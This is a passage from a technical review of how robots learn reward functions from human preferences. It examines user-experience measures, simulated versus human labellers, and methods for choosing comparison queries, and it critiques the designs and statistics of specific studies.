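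In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had participants watch a simulated car drive, then asked them about both its questions and its driving. The car sometimes asked which of two actions to take next, such as slowing down or changing lanes. Depending on the method, it asked when the answer was likely to improve its driving, when it was uncertain, or at random. After five drives with each method, 22 people rated single statements from 1 to 7. The speed error is the average gap between the car's speed and the participant's preferred speed, among participants who cared more about speed than lane.

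| When the car asked | Asked at important points | Offered reasonable options | Drove as wanted | Speed error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer was valuable | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| When uncertain | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| At random | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 11.3 |

Participants were judging more than the driving. Asking when uncertain scored 1.4 points higher than asking at random for its options but 0.2 points lower for its timing. If participants had rated only the driving, the gap between the two methods would have been about the same in each column of ratings.

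The ratings did not isolate the part of the method that had changed. Both versions offered the two actions that the car estimated to be best, and differed only in whether the car asked at random moments or when it was uncertain. The options probably seemed less reasonable at random moments because often only one action made sense. The version that asked when uncertain also kept repeating the same question at consecutive steps, which may have lowered its rating for timing. Such ratings describe what people noticed, so researchers need other evidence to find the cause.

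The best method here leads on every measure, which makes its ratings the hardest to interpret, because its good driving may have raised all of them. Researchers could test this by showing every participant the same final behaviour, whichever method they had used. Any remaining difference in the process ratings would then have to come from the process.

### When the interface hides the difference

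*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in NASA-TLX scores between two methods that differed greatly on other measures. Twenty-six people used a joystick to show a simulated robot arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. Half taught a robot that requested demonstrations in gradually harder situations, and half taught one that made requests based on its uncertainty. The robots learned from demonstrations rather than preferences, but preference studies can have the same measurement problem.

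With the gradual method, the median total time was about 60% lower, and the median number of failed attempts was 5 instead of 11. Workload was lower on all six scales, but none of the differences was significant. Average effort was almost identical, at 9.70 and 9.77.

Hou and colleagues suspect that the joystick was so awkward that it overshadowed the difference between the algorithms, and many participants complained about it. The nearly equal effort scores fit this explanation, since everyone used the same joystick. But the total time ran from the start of the robot's training, so much of the time saved may have been waiting, which isn't very demanding. The study could also have missed large differences, since each group had only 13 people. Median temporal demand was 5 with the gradual method and 15 with the other, which doesn't match the paper's description of workload as the "same level".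 Testing both algorithms with the joystick and with an easier controller would show whether the joystick was the cause.

Open-ended questions did reveal a difference. Eight of the 13 people who taught with the gradual method described its strategy of moving from easy to hard situations. Only one of the other 13 recognised that their robot was asking about areas where it lacked confidence. The two groups differed a lot in their understanding of the robot, which the NASA-TLX does not measure.

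### A good score without a rival

In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) used preference learning to find the game-controller vibration each person liked best. Thirteen people compared 40 pairs of vibrations in an average of 12 minutes and 43 seconds, and reported a mean workload of 3.71 out of 20. Effort was higher, at 7.69, and varied widely between people.

These scores suggest that the task was tolerable, but they don't show that this method is less work than any other, because participants rated only this one. Choosing pairs at random might also have scored 3.71, since comparing two vibrations is easy however a program selects them. Participants also tuned their favourite vibrations by hand, which the paper describes as more demanding for non-experts. Separate workload scores for comparing and tuning would have tested that claim. The paper argues that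 people are good at comparing things but poor at rating them on a fixed scale, which is another reason to have them compare methods.

The single questionnaire items written for the study show why wording needs testing. One was "I understood what each parameter controls", but participants controlled the parameters only when they tuned vibrations by hand. Another asked how satisfied they were with the recommended vibration, which doesn't fit answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Average ratings were also close to the maximum, at 6.69 out of 7 for ease of use and 6.54 for satisfaction, so a better method would have had little room to score higher.

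High satisfaction also didn't mean that the learned reward was precise. The reward correctly predicted 92.3% of the test choices, but each person made only four, and three of those compared the program's top choice with a vibration it ranked lower. On average, the reward ranked nearly a fifth of all possible vibrations above the one the person had tuned by hand as their best. People may have been happy with the recommendation because many vibrations felt good enough.

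### Should experience count?

One argument for measuring user experience is that an accurate method is useless if people won't use it. Dennler and colleagues argue that the teaching process strongly influences whether people adopt a robot, and they measured ease of use because earlier research had linked it to actual use. Their participants taught the robot for only about five minutes per task, so the study couldn't test whether anyone would keep using it at home.

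Experience may also affect what the robot learns. Habibian and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people give fewer wrong answers to easier questions, which helps the robot learn faster. Their follow-up study shows that experience can also affect how much time people spend, since those who understood what the robot knew could stop sooner.

The main objection to relying on measures of user experience is that a pleasant process may teach a worse reward. In simulations by Habibian and colleagues, purely revealing queries were easy to answer and kept users well informed, but the robot learned about as slowly as it did from random queries. A study that measured only ease and understanding would have favoured the revealing queries. A questionnaire at the end of a session also can't detect an error that appears only later, such as when the robot moves to a different kitchen.

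If researchers care about user experience only because it improves answers or saves time, they can measure accuracy and minutes directly and use the ratings to explain the results. If they also care about adoption or sparing users frustration, the ratings deserve weight of their own. How much accuracy is worth giving up for a better experience depends on the task. A toy robot with slightly wrong gestures does little harm, but a robot arm that carries hot coffee past someone's face needs an accurate reward even if teaching it is tedious.

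## Simulated users and real people

Most comparisons of preference-based methods use simulated users, because researchers can then score the results exactly and repeat the experiment with new random seeds. Real people would also take far longer. Comparing two methods on four tasks, with ten runs per method on each task, takes 80 runs. If every run needs 1,000 answers at four seconds each, people would spend about 89 hours answering. Researchers often can't reuse the answers, because each agent produces its own behaviour for people to compare.

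A simulated user usually adds up the reward in each segment under one fixed reward function and picks the segment with the higher total. A real person may care about things that the benchmark's reward leaves out, notice only part of a segment, see no difference between the options or click the wrong button. If these differences harm every method equally, tests with simulated users give scores that are too high but still rank the methods correctly. The ranking may be wrong if some methods are harmed more than others.

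### The six teachers in B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated users that make mistakes, which they call teachers. It has four tasks. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot each have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. A teacher compares two segments as follows:

1. It discards the query if both segments have a total reward below a threshold, since neither shows the desired behaviour.
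2. It declares a tie if the two totals differ by less than a second threshold.
3. Otherwise, it picks a segment with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a weighted total in which earlier steps can count for less.
4. It reverses its choice with a fixed probability.

The weighted total in step 3 is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the segment, $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip.

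The oracle never makes mistakes, and each of the other five teachers differs from it in one way. In the last column's example, segment A earns rewards of 6, 2 and 0 (8 in total), and segment B earns 0, 2 and 5 (7 in total). The thresholds in the example are invented.

| Teacher | Difference from the oracle | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stochastic | Rationality of 1 instead of infinity | A with probability 0.73 |
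| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its choices | A with probability 0.90 |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close | Tie, if the threshold is 2 |
| Skip | Discards the query if both totals are low | No answer, if the threshold is 10 |
| Myopic | $\gamma$ of 0.9 instead of 1 | B |

The myopic teacher picks B because B ends well. With the earlier steps discounted, A's total is 6.66 and B's is 6.80.

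The stochastic teacher errs mostly when two segments have similar total rewards, while the mistake teacher is as likely to prefer a fall to a good walk as it is to pick the worse of two similar walks. The stochastic teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the rewards. It picks the worse segment 27% of the time if the totals differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5. The same rationality value can therefore produce frequent errors on one task and almost none on another.

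### How errors changed the results

Lee and colleagues used these teachers to compare two methods. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, and trains its policy with PPO, which learns only from recent behaviour. PEBBLE uses SAC, which also learns from old behaviour. PEBBLE recalculates its stored rewards whenever the reward network changes. Before the first query, its agent tries to reach as many different states as possible, so that the first queries show varied behaviour.

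Lee and colleagues tuned each method separately for each task. They gave both methods the practice phase and the same rule for choosing queries, which favours pairs on which several reward networks disagree. The comparison therefore mainly reflects differences in how the two methods train their policies. It probably understates PEBBLE's advantage over the original 2017 method, which had no practice phase. They ran each method ten times and reported the interquartile mean of the normalised return, or of the success rate for the arm tasks.

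PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, and by a large margin on the arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, equal and skip teachers, but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, whose answers can be wrong. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that moves every label slightly towards a tie, didn't help.

On the four-legged robot, the equal and skip teachers outperformed the oracle. The oracle has to pick a winner even when the two totals are almost identical, which may lead the reward network to exaggerate tiny differences. A teacher that can declare a tie avoids this, so an error-free user is not necessarily the best to learn from.

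B-Pref simulates one human weakness at a time, which helps researchers find what harms a method, but a real person may have all of these weaknesses at once. It also uses assumed error rates instead of estimating them from people's answers. A method that works when 10% of answers are randomly reversed may still fail with people who consistently misjudge the same kind of behaviour.

Many later studies still use the error-free oracle. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested it against real people because it was the most common simulated user. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe labelling by the true reward as common practice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from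 Preferences* uses a noisier simulated user, with a rationality of 7 and returns put on a common scale. Between 5% and 15% of its answers are wrong on each task, so its error rate varies less with the size of the rewards.

### Contractors and a simulated user

Christiano and colleagues had already compared simulated users with real people in 2017. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then asked them to compare one- to two-second clips. The contractors gave 700 answers for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games.

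On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged walker, where human answers did significantly better. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped the robot learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

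On most of the games, human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated user that gave 40% fewer. There were two notable exceptions:

- **Qbert:** The agent never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of this game are confusing.
- **Enduro:** The agent did better with human answers. In this racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any reward. People rewarded it for getting closer to the cars ahead.

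Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results average five runs for the robots and three for the games. One of the researchers gave the answers for two robot tasks. Small differences between the human and simulated results therefore mean little, but the explanations for Ant and Enduro are plausible. In both, people rewarded useful intermediate steps that the simulated user undervalued or ignored. A method can therefore learn more from people than from a simulated user, even when researchers score the behaviour by the simulated user's own reward.

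### Fifty people per question

Metcalf and colleagues ran a much larger test with a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. The 2,033 people they recruited online gave about 280,000 answers. Fifty people judged each pair of clips and could choose either clip, a tie or "cannot tell". The researchers used the most common answer as the label and discarded the pair if that answer was "cannot tell".

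Each task had ten rounds of questions, the last after 190,000 training steps. In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs and the researchers trained the reward on 100 of them. The policies then continued training until step 500,000 without new answers. The table gives the average return as a share of that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
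| Up to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After 190,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After 190,000 | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Simulated labels and labels from real people worked equally well until the questions stopped, with no difference at step 190,000. After that, the policies trained on simulated labels performed better, especially on standing.

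Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide the robot once its behaviour is close to the target, but their data suggest that the comparisons were getting easier. Agreement within the crowd, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Another possible explanation is that people agreed on a standard that differed from the true reward. The policy that learned walking from the crowd ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground, and people may not have objected.

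Random mistakes are an unlikely cause of the gap because the crowd is so large. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the better clip, the majority vote of 50 people is right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote can't remove a bias that most people share, and random reversals like those of B-Pref's mistake teacher don't imitate such a bias. Most robots would have to rely on a single user, who has the same biases and makes many more random mistakes than a crowd's majority vote.

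The comparison was more direct in the first round because the crowd and the simulated user judged the same clips. Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward on each set of labels, then trained each policy for another 20,000 steps.

| Task | Matching labels (%) | Return, crowd labels | Return, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

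Crowd labels did better than the simulated user's on all three tasks. The clips mostly showed aimless movement, and the crowd often called a tie, while the simulated user never did. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties explain the crowd's advantage. That would fit the success of B-Pref's equal teacher on the four-legged robot.

The results also suggest, though only weakly, that two sets of labels can differ a lot and still train similar policies. Running had the fewest matching labels but the smallest gap in return. However, the policy trained on the true reward had probably barely learned to run by then, so its return was easy to match.

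Choosing only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help. On the walking task, those pairs gave a return of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for randomly chosen pairs and 0.49 for the pairs with the least agreement. People probably agree most on obvious comparisons, which teach the reward network little.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated users are good enough for developing methods and testing their parts, although they warn that, late in training, the results may not carry over to people. But their experiment tested only one way of learning from preferences, so it shows how human answers change that method's score but not whether they would change its rank among other methods.

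### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and can't try out actions itself. Researchers can therefore collect human answers once and test many methods on them, which removes much of the cost of using real people.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee et al., 2023) compared three methods with both human and simulated answers. Two of them, PT+IQL and PT+CQL, learn the same reward network, Preference Transformer, but train the policy with different algorithms. The third, DPPO, trains the policy directly on predicted preferences without a reward function. With human answers on six sets of walking, hopping and running data, PT+CQL averaged 62.2, PT+IQL 67.8 and DPPO 78.8, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

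PT+IQL and DPPO scored about the same with simulated answers as with real people's answers, but PT+CQL did much worse. The three methods stayed in the same order, with PT+CQL further behind the others. Testing only with simulated answers would have underrated PT+CQL. Both PT methods use the same kind of reward network, so the effect of the labels seems to depend on how the policy learns from the reward.

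Some of the human answers in this study came from the researchers themselves, who labelled several of the datasets according to written rules. For a kitchen robot, they preferred the clip in which it completed more of the required tasks, then the one with fewer irrelevant tasks. Labels like these may be closer to a simulated user's answers than a typical person's would be.

Luu and colleagues tested their method, VOTP, in a similar way. VOTP needs only ten labelled pairs. It uses a pretrained video model to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled pairs, then gives those pairs matching labels. The human answers for the hopping and walking data came from an existing dataset, and four people without a robotics background supplied the answers for the robot arm. Scores for the arm are success rates, and the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

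| Task | Simulated answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay data | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 |
| Walker, medium-expert data | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 |
| Open a door | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 |
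| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The average fell by only 3.1 points, and the two walker tasks account for all of that drop. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 17.3-point drop on the walker's medium-expert data, but it could easily explain the drop on its medium-replay data. The average therefore hides a serious failure on one task, because the source of the answers made almost no difference on several others.

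These results also don't show how the methods would rank with human answers, because Luu and colleagues tested only VOTP with them. A simpler baseline that learns from the ten labelled pairs alone scored 103.4 on the walker's medium-expert data with simulated answers. This is higher than VOTP's 90.8 with human answers, but the baseline might also have done worse with real people.

For another dataset, of a hopping robot, Luu and colleagues used human answers even in their main comparison, because simulated answers had been ineffective for all the baselines, even in large numbers. One possible reason is that a robot can earn a high reward in a short clip by lunging forward, even if it is about to fall, whereas a person can see that it is losing its balance. Methods therefore don't always learn more easily from simulated users than from real people.

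### Does the best method stay the best?

Two studies from 2026 give more direct evidence about rankings, but their results differ. The subspace-inference study compared five ways of estimating a reward network's uncertainty. Each had an active variant, which chose the queries expected to provide the most information, and a variant that chose queries at random. With simulated answers, the active variant learned significantly faster for three of the five methods. For PreferenceEKF, the method the paper introduces, the advantage was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.077).

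When the researchers used answers from a crowd instead, no active variant beat its random counterpart, and none of the methods predicted the answers well. The researchers attribute the poor predictions to differences between people, since their method assumes that all the answers come from one person. This assumption could also undermine active selection. If half the crowd prefers speed and half prefers stability, the program may keep selecting questions about that trade-off even though more answers would not resolve the disagreement.

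This result is a reason for caution about training one reward on many people's answers, but it doesn't show that active selection fails for individual users. Testing that would require each person to teach a separate reward. The crowd's answers differ from the simulated ones in two ways, since they come from real people and from more than one person, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

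In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, by contrast, the method that did better in simulation also did better with real people. The paper introduces R4, which learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and compares it with an earlier method, RbRL. RbRL sets boundaries between the ratings and pushes each clip's predicted return towards the middle of its rating's range. R4 takes one clip from each rating and only requires their predicted returns to be in the right order.

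The theory behind R4 assumes that people rate without error, so that each rating covers its own range of true returns. The eight participants in the user study broke this assumption by often giving different ratings to behaviours with the same return. R4 still outperformed RbRL. It may have helped that R4 doesn't require people to share RbRL's boundaries. But eight people are too few to show that the advantage would hold for most users.

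A small lead in simulation is weak evidence that a method will also do better with real people. A large lead is more likely to hold, especially if the method doesn't rely on an assumption that simulated users satisfy by design. For example, many simulated users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and many methods assume this model when they learn, so those methods may do better in simulation than they would with people.

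### What counts as the truth about a person?

Most of these studies scored human teaching against a benchmark's reward, although nobody had shown that this reward matched what the participants wanted. "Ground truth" can mean at least three things for a real person.

Studies with real people can assign participants a goal. Christiano et al. and Metcalf et al. each told participants what the robot should do, then scored the agents with a formula the participants never saw. The instructions and the formula can differ, as they did for the Ant task, so a low score may reflect this mismatch rather than poor learning.

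It can also be a private preference, such as how close a robot should come to someone's face. This is closer to how people would use a robot at home, but researchers then have to rely on held-out answers or the person's own ratings of the behaviour.

Finally, it may be only a tendency to answer one way more often than the other. Suppose a person picks A over B with probability $p$ every time they see the pair, and each answer is independent of the last. The chance that they answer the same way twice is

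$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The repeat rate is 0.79 if $p$ is 0.88 and only 0.52 if $p$ is 0.6. Researchers can use it to estimate the best accuracy that any learned reward could achieve. If people repeat 79% of their answers, the limit is between 79% and 88%. It is 88% if they are equally unsure about every pair, and 79% if they are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be close to the limit. If people remember their first answer, the repeat rate and the estimated limit will both be too high.

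People may change an answer because their standards have changed, not because they made a mistake. The R4 paper cites research on this effect, called "response shift". A clip of a robot staggering forward may seem good when every other clip shows it falling, but bad once it can walk. R4's program allows for this by merging the lowest ratings as the agent improves and adding new ones at the top. B-Pref's teachers never change their standards, so the benchmark can't show whether a method works when people's standards change.

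Some people may also have no settled preference until a question makes them choose. Their answer may then depend on which options they see or how those options are worded, and there may be no stable reward function to recover. A simulated user always has one, so simulations can't reveal this problem.

Asking the same person the same question again would help distinguish these cases. Answers that vary at random within a single session are probably noise, while a steady shift in one direction probably means the person's standards are changing. Metcalf and colleagues couldn't make this check because their platform did not let anyone judge the same pair twice. The low agreement in their first round could mean that participants had different tastes, or that each was unsure. Different tastes are a reason to learn a separate reward for each user, but separate rewards won't make answers easier to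 predict if people are simply unsure.

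## Comparing ways of choosing the questions

A robot that learns from comparisons has to decide which behaviours to show. Several studies keep the form of the answer fixed and mainly change how the robot decides. Finding the best series of questions in advance takes too much computation, so most programs choose one question at a time, using a rule that scores each possible question.

### Volume removal and information gain

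Volume removal is one such rule. When a Bayesian program updates the probability of each set of candidate weights after an answer, the results add up to less than one until it rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If $\bar P(q)$ is the predicted chance of answer $q$, averaged over the candidates, the expected shortfall is

$$1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2$$

With two options, its highest value is 0.5, which it reaches when the program thinks both answers are equally likely.

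Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with two identical motions always gets this top score. Every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves every candidate's probability. This removes half the volume, but rescaling restores the belief the program started with. Programs that use volume removal still learn in practice because their search for the best question is imperfect and usually settles on a different one. Even then, the chosen question may be whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could answer.

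Information gain avoids this problem. It measures how much the answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer. The second term is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights they might have, and it is low when the choice would be easy for them. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer easily and whose answer the robot can't predict.

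For example, suppose the weights (0.7, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) are equally likely and the person's rationality is 5.

| Features of the two options | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

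Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, while information gain favours the options that differ most. But the scores are only as accurate as the model of the person. If the program assumes a rationality of 1, the second question's information gain is only 0.02 bits. The model also treats a choice as easy whenever the rewards are far apart, but people may find it hard for other reasons, such as having to weigh several differences at once.

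If the program chooses one question at a time by information gain, picks from a fixed set and calculates the scores exactly, three times as many questions are guaranteed to be enough to get about 95% of the information that the best possible series would provide. Bıyık and colleagues also derived a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when every question's penalty exceeds its gain. The designer has to decide how many bits justify another question. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty using simulated users, based on when alignment levelled off.

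### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the rules with 100 simulated users on each of four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. The program learned faster with information gain on all four. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than to random questions. Letting users answer "about equal" improved the results of both rules, but information gain still did better. It probably had an advantage because the simulated users chose their answers according to the same model that the program used to calculate information gain.

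In the user study, 15 people taught the simulated car and tosser, and 12 taught a real Fetch robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen with each rule, in shuffled order, without knowing which rule was used for which question. After each answer, they rated how easy the question was to answer.

Participants found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). With volume removal, they more often said they couldn't tell the options apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tosser. The test for ease treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, so its p-values are only a rough guide. Shuffling the questions was a good way to hide which rule chose each one, but it also kept participants from judging the overall experience of teaching with either rule.

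For the car and the tosser, participants also watched the best motion under each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the motion from the reward learned with information gain. However, the researchers measured this by asking for agreement with "Trajectory A better aligns with my preferences than trajectory B", where A was the information gain motion. People tend to agree with statements, so the wording favoured information gain. Swapping the letters for half the participants would have removed this bias.

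Ease and accuracy improved together because people find options that look different easier to compare and make fewer mistakes when choosing between them. But the study shows only that information gain produces easier questions than volume removal, which is a weak baseline for ease. When Habibian and colleagues compared information gain with questions that also revealed what the robot had learned, people found the pure information gain questions harder.

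### Why information gain stops showing good behaviour

In simulations by Habibian and colleagues, users answered "I don't know" to information gain questions more often as the robot learned. The options in these questions can also become less appealing.

If every possible motion is a point in a ball of radius 1, and "up" is the direction of the person's true weights, then a motion's reward is its height and the best motion is at the top. The first term of information gain favours options that are equally good, and so at the same height, according to the robot's current estimate. The second term favours options that are far apart. Two points at the same height can be 2 apart at the equator, where the reward is 0, but only 1.2 apart at a height of 0.8, and at the top there is only one point. Information gain therefore picks options around the equator.

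At first, the robot's estimate of "up" is poor, so its equator passes through some motions that the person likes and some that they dislike. As the estimate improves, this equator approaches the true one, and the rewards of all the options approach 0. The best option the person sees therefore gets worse as the robot learns. Choosing also gets harder, because the person likes all the options about equally.

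Real motions don't fill a neat ball, so the effect could be weaker in practice, but *Improving through Interaction* found the effect in four simulated robot tasks. In those tasks, the average reward of the options chosen by information gain stayed within about 0.01 of zero.

### CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG

The Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES) is a general search method that looks for good behaviour directly:

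1. It draws a few motions from a bell-shaped cloud of points in the feature space.
2. The person ranks them.
3. It moves the centre of the cloud towards the motions they ranked highly, and stretches the cloud in directions that have led to improvement.

The options get better over time, so the person can see progress. But most samples from a bell-shaped distribution fall near its centre, and the distribution usually narrows as the search closes in on a good region. The options then look almost identical, so people make mistakes when they rank them, and those mistakes can shift the distribution in the wrong direction.

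Dennler and colleagues designed CMA-ES-IG to keep the progress but make the options easier to tell apart. It draws many motions from the same cloud, groups them into as many clusters as there are options, and shows the motion at the centre of each cluster. "IG" stands for information gain, but clustering imitates only its second term, because it spreads the options out but does nothing to make them equally good.

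To compare the three methods, 100 simulated users each answered 30 questions, ranking four motions each time. The robot learned weights from the rankings in the same way for every method, so only the questions differed. The table gives alignment averaged over the whole session, so faster learning raises the score. Option quality is the average true reward of the motions shown, also over the whole session.

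| Measure | Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| Alignment | 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 |
| Alignment | 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| Alignment | 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 |
| Option quality | 4 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Option quality | 32 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Information gain was the most accurate method with four features and the least accurate with 32. Regret showed the same reversal. *Improving through Interaction* relates this to a pattern in optimisation, where Bayesian methods tend to do best with fewer than ten dimensions and methods like CMA-ES do better with more. One likely reason is that a limited set of sampled weights covers a large space poorly, making the calculated information gain less reliable. With 32 features, information gain also took 6.3 seconds to choose each question, while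 CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds.

The four simulated robot tasks, each with four features, were landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. The paper concludes that CMA-ES-IG's accuracy was never more than 0.03 worse than the other methods'. This holds for the first three tasks, where information gain's alignment was 0.012 to 0.015 higher than CMA-ES-IG's. The conclusion is uncertain for the voice task, because the main results give alignments of 0.852 for information gain and 0.801 for CMA-ES-IG, a gap of 0.051, while the appendix gives a gap of 0.015.

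### Fourteen people teach two robots

Dennler and colleagues then tested the three methods with 14 people aged 19 to 32. In one half of the session, participants taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon. In the other half, they taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger through movement. A neural network had summarised the arm's recorded motions with four features and Blossom's with six.

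Participants used each method once in each half and ranked three motions per question. They rated each method's ease of use and perceived adaptation from 0 to 8. At the end of each half, they ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

| Method | Ease of use | Perceived adaptation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
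| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG ranked significantly higher than both CMA-ES and information gain, and people felt the robot adapted more with it. Its advantage over CMA-ES on adaptation was borderline (p = 0.033) and might not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. It was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES (p = 0.016) but not than information gain (p = 0.223). The ease-of-use results fit the theory, since both CMA-ES-IG and information gain spread their options out.

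Information gain ranked last even though its average ease of use was higher than CMA-ES's. Participants may have cared more about seeing the robot improve than about having distinct options, but the study can't establish this because none of the differences between information gain and CMA-ES were significant. Waiting time doesn't explain the low ranking, since every method chose its questions in less than a second.

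The button that showed the robot's current best motion let participants check its progress even when the options were mediocre, yet information gain still came last. The paper doesn't report how often people used the button, so many may have judged progress from the options alone.

The study doesn't show which method learned people's preferences most accurately, because participants' true weights were unknown and the researchers didn't set aside any rankings to test predictions. With four features, the simulations suggest that information gain would be slightly more accurate, so participants may have preferred a method that learned a little less about them. The simulations also suggest that CMA-ES-IG would be more accurate and more pleasant with dozens of features, but nobody has tested that with people.

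*Improving through Interaction*, the 2026 journal version of the 2024 paper, reports the same average scores from the same 14 participants. It adds simulations and more detailed statistics but isn't a replication, so the two papers together provide evidence from one small group recruited at a university.

### Changing which behaviours the robot considers

A scoring rule can only choose among the candidate questions it is given. If every route in a test scene is paved, no question can reveal whether someone would let a delivery robot cross grass. *CRED* still scores questions by information gain but generates better candidates.

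The program draws possible weights from its belief, keeps a varied set, and works out the best behaviour for each. It then picks the pair of behaviours with the highest information gain. Each option should look purposeful because it is the best behaviour for some possible set of weights. The program also searches over imagined surroundings, for example by changing the terrain along a route or moving objects on a table, to find a scene in which the pair is most informative.

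The user study compared CRED with two other methods. One generated random behaviours in random surroundings and chose between them by information gain. The other added random variations to the behaviour that was best under the robot's average belief, and kept the surroundings fixed. Twenty-five people answered six questions per task with each method. The instructions were to avoid carrying a cup over electronics in the tabletop task and to avoid asphalt roads in the delivery task.

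The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and assigned rewards, and ease is how easy it was to choose, rated from 1 to 7.

| Method | Accuracy, tabletop | Accuracy, delivery | Workload | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random behaviour, random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Average belief, fixed surroundings | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

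CRED had the best result on every measure. The paper reports that its advantages were significant except for tabletop accuracy compared with the random method, where a few participants may have ignored the instructions. The random method learned more accurately than the average-belief method, but people found its questions harder and more work. The paper reports no test of that difference, so it may be due to chance. A plausible cause is that the random behaviours didn't have to reach the goal, which made them varied and informative but hard to interpret.

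This may also explain why the random method did about as well as CRED on the delivery task in simulation but clearly worse with real people. A simulated user calculates the reward of a wandering route perfectly, while a person has to work out what the robot is doing.

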